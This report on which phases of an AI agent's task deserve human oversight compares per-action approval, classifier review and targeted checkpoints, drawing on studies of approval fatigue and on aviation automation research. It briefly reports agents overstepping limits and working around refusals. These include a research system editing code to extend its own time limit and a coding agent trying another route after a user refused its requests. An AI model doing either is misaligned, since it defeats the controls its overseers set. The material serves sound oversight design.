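# Which phases of an AI agent's task should get human oversight

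## An agent's task, its phases and the forms of oversight

An AI agent is, roughly, a language model that can act as well as write, though the term has no settled definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), adds that an agent has some independence in planning and making decisions over several steps towards a goal set by a user, which is what most people have in mind when they use the word.

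Agents write software, answer customers and do office work in sales and finance. They also make mistakes, a few of which cost money or destroy data. The usual remedy is human oversight, in which a person supervises the agent to catch failures and deal with them. But an agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and the person has limited attention, so the problem is deciding where to focus it.

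### From a goal to a result

A language model alone produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. When the model's output names a tool and supplies its inputs (a tool call), the harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next call. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) therefore treats the agent as a combination of model, harness and environment, working under authority that a person or institution has delegated. The same model may behave quite differently in a different harness.

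Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Nobody wrote these steps beforehand, and each one depends on what the last one turned up.

An agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of steps it takes on one task, from the goal to the delivered result. Its trace is the readable record of those steps. Both differ from the outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

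This report uses one invented example throughout. A company asks an agent to reconcile and pay 300 supplier invoices. Reconciling means checking each invoice against what the company ordered and received. The agent takes 60 steps and does most of the work in a copy of the accounts that anyone can delete and recreate. It writes to three suppliers, and a second agent that specialises in payments takes over for part of the job. One step pays all the approved invoices in a single batch. Another deletes records that the agent has marked as duplicates, with no backup. At the end, a clerk takes over the file and the agent writes a report.

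Such a task can go wrong in two places before any payment is made. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society that draws on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, Passi and Singh call the space between what a user asks for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. A user who gives an agent a goal also gives it discretion over how to reach that goal. If the company tells the agent to pay what it owes, the agent might plan to pay every invoice that matches an order, including invoices for goods that never arrived. That is a failure between goal and plan. Or the plan might be sound, but two suppliers use the same invoice number, and at step 31 the agent matches one supplier's bill to the other's order. A person reading the plan could catch only the first mistake, while a person looking at step 31 alone could catch only the second.

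Passi and Singh recount tests of the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. The testers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over it, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The problem arose during execution, since the goal was fine and the plan presumably was too.

### Six phases

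A phase is a stretch of a trajectory or a kind of step within it. Six phases are worth separating when deciding where people should look.

| Phase | What happens | In the invoice task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | A person states the goal and its limits | The company asks the agent to reconcile and pay the invoices | 1 |
| Plan | The agent sets out how it will reach the goal | Rules for matching, paying and deleting | 1 |
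| Reversible work | The agent takes steps that someone can cheaply undo | Matching invoices in the working copy | 50 |
| Irreversible action | The agent does something that nobody can undo at acceptable cost | Three emails, one payment batch, one deletion of records | 5 |
| Handoff | Work passes to another agent, session or person, with the knowledge needed to continue it | To the payments agent, then to the clerk | 2 |
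| Delivery | The agent presents its result | The final report | 1 |

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides the task more coarsely, into specification, action and inspection. This division works well for the paper's questions about responsibility, but it puts entering a formula in a working copy and making a bank transfer in the same phase. Distinguishing between the two is essential for anyone deciding where to direct human attention.

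Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on how people have set things up. A deletion can be undone if there is a good backup. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can undo the edits, but these copies can't undo a change to a remote database. IMDA points out that a change may also be hard to reverse because it commits the organisation to a contract or a sale. IMDA's standard examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments, which are also the ones in the invoice task.

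Such actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents running on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a Claude model classified the calls, nearly half of them came from software engineering, and the sample counted single calls, which gives long coding jobs with many small edits a lot of weight. In the invoice task the share is 5 in 60, or about 8%, ten times as high. The share for an agent that moves money or writes to outsiders may well be closer to that than to the average.

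Handoffs should be treated as a separate phase because information gets lost in them. In Claude Code, a new session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones, and when the main agent calls on an assistant agent, it gets back only a summary of that agent's work.

The phases in the table need not occur in order. Anthropic's documentation describes the stages of its own agent's loop as blending together and repeating. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, explain that new sub-goals emerge during the work, outside circumstances change, and the agent has to replan. Suppose that at step 20 the invoice agent finds bills in a foreign currency that its plan does not mention, makes up a rule for them and carries on. The person who approved the original plan has never seen the new one. The agent may also send the emails in the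 middle of the reversible work. So a design that puts a check "after the plan" has to specify what happens when the plan changes, whereas a check on every payment applies regardless of when the payment comes up.

### Four forms of oversight

Approving beforehand means that the agent shows a person a proposal, which may be an entire plan or one payment, and waits for the answer. The point where it waits is called a checkpoint. (Anthropic's documentation uses the same word for saved copies of files.) A person can also set limits in advance. Forbidding the agent to delete anything in a certain folder, for example, answers all such requests at once, so the person need not be there when they arise. Both methods are common. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accept written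 rules. Limits alone are not enough, because an agent that replans will need permissions that nobody foresaw.

Watching means reading the trace as it grows, and interrupting means stopping or redirecting the agent mid-run. People often call both "monitoring", but either can exist without the other. As Passi and Singh note, a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. A user who does see the problem may still be too late to stop it. In Claude Code, the escape key cancels a running tool call at once, but a typed correction waits until the calls already under way have finished. If the invoice agent worked this way, a "wait" typed during the payment batch would take effect after the money had gone.

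Interrupting an agent can partly replace approving its actions. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it take more actions without approval than new users did, but interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action to stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

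Reviewing afterwards means examining the result, the trace or both once the agent has stopped. It may be the form of oversight people rely on most. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at work, and the developers discussed this kind of review most. They rarely watched an agent as it ran, but they did put effort into configuring it before giving it a task and then working out a plan with it, which the study counts as two separate kinds of oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews date from the summer of 2025, so this is evidence about one group of heavy users at one time. Reviewing afterwards also suits developers particularly well, because they can still change most of what they review.

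For the invoice company, any of the four forms would do for the 50 steps in the working copy, where a mistake found late means some rework. With the payment batch, only approval beforehand or a very quick interruption keeps the money in the account. Zhu and Cai argue that consulting a person after an irreversible act is notification, not control. Reviewers can still find out what went wrong and improve next month's run.

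### Two aims and one question

Oversight has two aims that are easy to confuse: getting the task right and preventing harm. Anthropic reports that Descript, a company whose agent edits videos, tests it on three criteria: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". The first is about harm and the other two are about the task. IMDA makes a related distinction between erroneous actions, which are simply incorrect, and unauthorised ones, which fall outside what the agent may do. An agent can fail at one aim without failing at the other. The invoice agent might reconcile all 300 invoices correctly and then delete records that the company has a legal duty to keep. Or it might get the whole reconciliation wrong in a working copy that nobody uses, and harm no one.

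To judge whether the reconciliation is right, a reviewer has to know the accounts and follow the agent's reasoning, but can often do so at leisure. Checks that prevent harm may take much less understanding, but they have to happen before the agent acts. For example, a clerk who knows nothing about the invoices could check that the batch total is under the agreed ceiling, that every payment goes to an account already on file, and that there is a backup. A computer program could do most of these checks.

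The aims coincide again at the payment batch, where undetected errors from up to 50 steps become actual payments. IMDA gives a similar example from supply chains, in which an agent invents an inventory figure and later steps order stock based on it. One careful look at the batch would not serve both aims, because the person approving it sees a total and a list of payees, and the mismatch at step 31 looks like any other line.

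Human oversight of an agent's task can take two broad forms. Under uniform approval, the agent asks permission before every action, or every action of a broad class, whatever the stakes. In the invoice task, that means at least 55 requests, 50 of which concern a disposable copy. Under phase-targeted oversight, people look at chosen phases and leave the rest to automatic checks or later review. For the same task, checkpoints at the plan, the two handoffs, the five irreversible actions and the final report would produce nine requests.

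Nine is not necessarily better than 55. The advantage of uniform approval is that nobody needs to know in advance which steps are dangerous. A targeted design depends on somebody having sorted the steps correctly, and an error in an unwatched step remains until another check happens to find it. But uniform approval can cause approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up, and Baum and colleagues make the more basic objection that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating. They also find reviews of aggregate patterns too coarse, because some harms become visible only after they have happened. They propose setting rules before the run, including conditions under which the agent must call a person in, and revising them after each run. Zhu and Cai argue that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong input in a later tool call, and that a person who sees every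 call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

Official advice leans towards targeted oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action in long chains, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Products are also moving away from requiring approval for every action, though not always towards more human checkpoints. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings required a person to approve each action. According to Anthropic's current documentation, in the usual starting mode an automatic classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones without asking anyone.

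## What approving every action achieves

Someone who approves every action can prevent harm only by spotting the dangerous request among the harmless ones. The most direct measurement of how often people do this is in Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why the company was making its automatic classifier the default on several subscription plans.

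### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and answered permission requests. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured.

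They stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the remaining cells of this table by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

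The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, about 5%. Adding their review after the classifier would have raised the total number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop may have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and so may be overrepresented in the later figure. The announcement doesn't explain how the researchers chose the moment for the swap.

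However, fatigue can't explain most of the failure. The testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even near the start, before they had much time to tire.

In the invoice task, the clerk who had to approve every action would reach the payment batch after most of the 50 requests about the working copy. If the clerk's attention declined as the testers' did, the catch rate would be close to its lowest for the request that matters most.

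### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex. That may be true, but the number is weak evidence for it. Let *p* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of harmless requests that the person refuses. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

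Suppose that 8 requests in 1,000 are dangerous. Three very different reviewers could produce the same approval rate:

| Dangerous requests refused (of 8) | Harmless requests refused (of 992) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22 | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 29 | 97% | 12.5% |
| 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

If reviewers went from catching no dangerous requests to catching all of them, the approval rate would change by *p*, or 0.8 percentage points here. A slight change in how often they reject harmless requests would hide that difference. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93%, and the rise since then is equally hard to interpret because users may have grown careless or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Measuring the catch rate requires showing reviewers a request known to be dangerous. The tester experiment was informative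 because it included a seeded error of this kind.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that switches permission prompts off. About 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. Requiring approval for every action gives no protection in a session where the user has turned the prompts off.

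### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live production database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Manual sessions had a higher rate of such harm at every severity level the company tested.

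This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems. Users who follow that advice do their most dangerous work in manual sessions, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions even if they reviewed the actions well.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, these rates would mean about 6 harmful sessions in manual mode (6.3% of 100) and 7 in automatic mode (2.4% of 300), so automatic mode would have slightly more harm overall. Anthropic's announcement gives no flagging rates, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

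Manual sessions can include actions that no one reviewed, because about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a request. The 6.3% figure is therefore good evidence that manual approval, as people practise it, lets serious harm through, but poor evidence of how much harm switching to automatic approval would prevent.

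### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic was judging its own product and had a commercial interest in the answer. It reports that business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more proposed code changes. This is a reason for caution, particularly about the classifier's 89%. The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result means little without a false alarm rate. The company's earlier post reports a reassuring rate of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, but the version of the classifier in that post also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They used 128 tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear, and found a far higher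 miss rate than Anthropic had.

None of this affects the human figure of 13.6%. With 1,053 people, its sampling error is only about two percentage points either way. A more serious problem is that the testers had no stake in the code. They might reasonably have approved a destructive command in a throwaway environment because there was nothing of value to destroy, so owners of real systems would probably do better.

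*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review, though the share for any single type was between 21% and 36%. The share who often approved at least one type this way was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types. These answers measure how often developers skip the check, not how many dangerous actions they miss, but they suggest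 that indifference alone doesn't explain the testers' result.

People did much better in an experiment in a different setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed and many people would welcome. Without it, the figure rises to about 68%.

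Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants had nothing to do except decide. They answered 18 requests, more than a third of which deserved refusal, so refusing was a normal part of the job. The interface also described each action in plain language, with the amount or recipient, whereas a developer typically sees a command. Even under these favourable conditions, 12 of the 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

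The clerk in the invoice task would probably fall between the two groups. The clerk has a stake in the company's money and might get readable requests, but would answer 55 of them, perhaps one or two of which should be refused.

### Why people approve without looking

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who read every request called it exhausting. Another said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

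About 77% of these practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at requests they did not expect. This uneven scrutiny is sensible, and it is already a rough version of phase-targeted oversight, since they decide which of the many requests to read. But they have to notice a dangerous request before they can decide to read it properly. Deadlines make that harder, and several interviewees described approving requests in a rush to deliver.

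All of this is self-reported, and people may well overestimate their own care. Around 70% of respondents said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate near 13.6%, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

Some approval systems learn from past approvals which actions to allow automatically. Salerno and colleagues conclude that if the user was tired or in a hurry, those approvals do not reflect what the user wants, and a system trained on them will make the user's lapses permanent.

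Often the request doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports about agents and their files, found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to escape hundreds of requests per session. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Even a fresh and conscientious clerk can't judge the invoice agent's request to "run batch.py", but could check a request to pay 212 invoices to 94 suppliers, two of them new. Poor wording might be part of the reason the testers missed so much at the beginning, which fatigue can't explain.

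Reviewers can also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews. From the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. But they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, and if it did, approving more of it with fewer comments would be rational. These reviewers were also examining finished work, and they still approved less than half of it, compared with 97% of permission requests.

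### What it costs to ask less often

Designers have long known about approval fatigue, and most products offer some way to reduce it. Wang and colleagues surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins, and found that each remedy in common use has a drawback. The most common remedy is a button that allows the same kind of action from then on. Each click lets the agent do more without asking, and few products give users a way to undo this. Granting permission for a whole session has the same problem on a larger scale.

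Products can also confine the agent to a sandbox, an isolated area where it may act freely, and ask for approval only when it needs to act outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that this cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. In the invoice task, a sandbox around the working copy would remove 50 of the 55 requests. But if someone has accidentally given the sandbox access to the live accounts, the agent can change them without asking anyone.

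A third approach is to estimate the risk of each action and ask for approval only for the risky ones. One such research system stopped every targeted attack in its tests and lost only 2% of its usefulness. As of April 2026, Wang and colleagues found no product that had adopted this approach, and none that automatically checked actions against the user's intent. The second finding was soon out of date, because Claude Code's classifier considers what the user asked for.

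In the survey, most of the products ask for approval while the agent runs, but only 5 of the 59 papers propose or study such a mechanism. The products usually show everyday requests as a raw command on a single line, and use their most informative displays, such as a side-by-side view of changes to a file or a summary of a plan, for rarer kinds of request.

### What uniform approval still offers

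An approval request makes the agent wait even when people give it little attention, so they can still refuse a payment before the money leaves the account. Some people do refuse actions, and Anthropic drew its 52 real cases of overreach partly from sessions in which an employee had done so. The company concedes that for someone who reviews every action carefully, moving to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

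However, an agent may still bring about the result that a person meant to prevent by refusing an action. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. If the clerk refuses to let the invoice agent delete the duplicate records, the agent might move them to a folder that the system empties every night. A refusal therefore needs to cover the result the person wants to avoid as well as the specific command.

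Approval also leaves a record of who allowed what and when. This record is useful after an incident, but a company can get most of the same information by having the software log every action. People seem to want such logs more than they keep them. In the practitioner survey, 58% asked for persistent information or audit logs, while only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agent actions. An approval record can also mislead, because the clerk may have pressed the button without understanding the request.

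The remaining benefit is familiarity with the work. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they understand an agent's work better when they can follow it, and one found it hard to make sense of a task after seeing only the final result. A clerk who reads each request to process an invoice, for example, may notice a wrong total sooner. Nobody in these studies tested whether approving requests builds understanding, and it probably builds little for the large share of people who skim or approve by default.

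### Whether fewer requests would get more attention

The tester experiment didn't test whether a person who gets five requests instead of 55 will examine each one properly. All the testers faced a stream of routine requests, and none had reason to think that a particular one was important. The early catch rate of 17% is the closest evidence it gives about a reviewer with few requests, and it is discouraging.

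In one condition of Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent 44 participants only the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than the 59.6% among those who saw everything. The difference may be chance in groups this small, but there is no sign that fewer requests improved anyone's judgement. However, 18 short requests would hardly tire anyone, so there was little fatigue to reduce.

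A third group of 35 wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions at the moment of action. They received about 11 requests each and approved two-thirds of the overreaching ones. Overall, the share they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved every action individually. Yan cannot say why, because the groups differed in several ways. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already made the important decisions. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a designer can't use that feeling as evidence that a check works.

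Some evidence suggests that well-chosen checks would work better. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, so they are willing to object when they can judge what they are shown. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were also less likely to approve destructive commands without reading them. Both findings are correlations, and both concern what the person sees as much as how often the agent asks. A direct test would give two groups the same agent and the same planted errors. One group would approve every action, and the other would review only the irreversible ones, each described in plain language.

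## How aviation divides work between pilots and automation

Aviation researchers have not run that test on AI agents, but since the 1950s they have studied the underlying problem of how to divide a job between people and machines when machines can do most of it. They call this function allocation. Airlines also have long experience with rules that depend on the phase of a flight.

### From Fitts's list to four stages

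In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues, writing about air traffic control, compared the abilities of people and machines. They considered people better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines faster and better at repetition and calculation. A designer could then give each task to whichever did it better.

Assigning each task to whoever does it better requires data on how well people and machines do it in the conditions of the new design. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 1985 verdict that such data did not exist and probably never would, and they think it has held up. The list of human and machine strengths is also out of date, because language models now improvise. Tasks assigned this way would need to be reassigned with every new model.

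In 1978, while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation in place of a simple choice between person and machine. At level one, the person does everything. At level five, the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at level ten it acts without regard to the person. An AI agent that needs approval for every action always operates at level five.

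In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages. A designer can automate each stage to a different level.

| Stage | Avoiding a mid-air collision | The invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Detecting the position and height of nearby aircraft | Reading invoices, orders and delivery notes |
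| Analysing it | Working out that two paths will cross | Finding that an invoice has no matching delivery |
| Choosing an action | Deciding that one aircraft should climb | Deciding to pay, reject or query the invoice |
| Carrying it out | Flying the climb | Sending the payment or the email |

A company could, for example, let the agent read and match all the invoices but leave the decision about each doubtful one to the clerk. Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge such a division mainly by how it affects people's workload, performance and understanding of what is going on.

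### Why stages are not phases

Nearly every one of the agent's 60 steps in the invoice task contains all four stages, although the table makes the task look like a single pass through them. At step 31, for example, the agent reads a bill, compares it with the orders, picks an order and records the match. Each stage is a kind of mental work, so all four recur in every phase.

This matters when someone turns the model into a rule. If the company automates the first three stages and requires a person's permission for every action, the clerk is back to 55 requests, because writing a match into the working copy is also an action. If the company automates all four stages throughout, the payment batch goes out without anyone looking at it. The level of automation has to vary with the phase as well as the stage. Parasuraman and colleagues allow for this by including how serious an action's consequences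 are among their criteria, but only as a secondary one.

The stages are more useful within a phase that a designer has already identified as dangerous. The clerk is asked to approve the payment batch after the agent has read, analysed and chosen, but before it acts. This is also the easiest point for software to add a person, because the harness can hold the tool call. Whether it is a good point depends on how people's understanding changes when a machine has already made the choice.

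### What people lose as automation does more

People who supervise automation can lose track of the situation and, over years, lose the skill to do the job themselves, so they perform badly when they suddenly have to take over. This out-of-the-loop problem is a familiar explanation for accidents after an autopilot disconnects. The most systematic evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of its researchers defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). The degree of automation (DOA) rises when the machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the trade-off in which a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

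Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. Since few of them reported the size of their effects, the researchers ranked the conditions and calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. Leaving aside a correction for ties:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs of conditions. The value of τ is 1 if performance improved with each increase in automation, and 1/3 if performance was worse at the higher degree in one of the pairs. The average values of τ across experiments were as follows.

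| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better results in routine operation and worse results when people had to take over. The evidence for the routine benefit is much stronger than for the other findings. Of the 11 experiments on awareness, five found a loss, four no effect and two an improvement. The average effects on workload and awareness are right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance, even on one-tailed tests, which are easier to pass.

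The rankings also leave out the size of every effect. A fall in successful recoveries from 95% to 90% and a fall from 95% to 20% would both give τ = −1 if they were statistically significant. So the meta-analysis can support a claim about the direction of an effect, but not an estimate of how much worse the invoice company's clerk would do.

"Broke down" here also means only that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. An agent that fails usually keeps working and may well report success, so the clerk first has to notice that something is wrong.

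### Whether choosing is the critical boundary

The researchers then looked for the point at which the trade-off becomes steep. They selected six experiments that compared automation that only helped people understand the situation with automation that also helped choose the action. In these, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown, compared with −0.34 in the full set. They concluded that the risk is greatest when the machine takes over the choice, and suggested that people remember and understand a situation better when they have worked out the response themselves. They advise keeping people involved in choosing and acting wherever recovery from failure is a serious concern.

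The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, with values of −0.82 and −1. The researchers also found the boundary by searching the results afterwards, so it is a good hypothesis but not an established finding.

A later, larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close and what to do. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. The software missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts in both groups, and the students who had only the highlighting resolved those missed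 conflicts faster.

However, one version only analysed, while the other both chose and acted, so the experiment can't show whether automating the choice or the action did the damage. It also gave each student six failures in about 90 minutes. People often miss the first failure of a reliable system and do better once they know it can fail, so experiments that repeat failures may overstate how well people handle them. A clerk whose agent goes wrong once a month gets much less practice at expecting failures.

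If automation should stop short of choosing, an approval button comes too late, because the invoice agent has already chosen the payments the clerk approves. For the few doubtful invoices, the company could instead show the clerk the bill, the order and the delivery note, ask what should happen, and only then reveal what the agent proposed. This takes more of the clerk's time per invoice, so it would suit a handful of cases but not 300. Nobody has tested it on agents in the work described here, but it follows more directly from the evidence than adding another confirmation box does.

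### Objections to dividing work this way

Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized function allocation as a whole in 2002, arguing that it assumes a designer can give a person's task to a machine while everything else stays the same. In practice, automation changes what the remaining people do and creates new work. They thought designers should ask how people and machines can work together as a team, which a table of who does what doesn't show.

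Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They wrote that automation changes human activity and can require new coordination, which was why they judged a design by its effects on people. But knowing that an agent chooses at level five isn't enough to know what the clerk's new job will be like. The clerk used to match invoices and, by doing so, learned which suppliers send duplicates. Now the clerk reviews matches made by an agent whose mistakes are different, and no longer learns this. The objection seems right to me as a warning about design, though it gives no reason to doubt the experiments.

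Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the findings, at least as a guide to skilled work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those the participants were military personnel working outside their speciality. The four values of τ for routine performance showed no pattern: −0.82, 0, 0 and 1.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the trade-off on professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator, and the experiment varied how much of the work a computer did. The operators' awareness rose with the degree of automation, though it had been expected to fall. The expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear.

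Wickens and colleagues replied with five criticisms, and two seem to me the most serious. First, the failure in the experiment was a plant valve that would not close, while the computer that guided the operators kept working, and good software for handling faults is unlikely to make people worse at handling them. Second, the test of awareness checked whether operators knew which measurements were important, which a trained operator may know without knowing their current values. The other three criticisms were that the experiment may have had too few crews to detect an effect, that it did not measure routine performance, and that it should have given more weight to the operators' own ratings, in which they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties as automation increased.

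Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), and they had other results to support it. Their earlier paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), describes four simulator studies. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient with no measurable effect on failures, awareness or workload, though the participants were mostly engineers working alone, not licensed crews. In another, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators helped when components failed. The researchers expected performance to suffer, but it did not.

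Wickens and his colleagues concede that the question is still open for complex work. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for people with brief training on a simple task, but unproven for experienced crews. An accounts clerk has professional knowledge of the subject but may have had only ten minutes' instruction in supervising the agent. In that case, I would plan for the trade-off without relying on any estimate of its size.

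The critics have a stronger case against single scales of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator which found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed scale of automation levels and then dropped them. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently, in combinations that don't fit any such scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) still sets out five levels according to the user's role, from operator to observer, and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them for grading risk. A single grade for the whole agent hides the most important difference, which is that the invoice company would want to be an observer during the matching and an approver at the payment batch.

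### Rules tied to phases of flight

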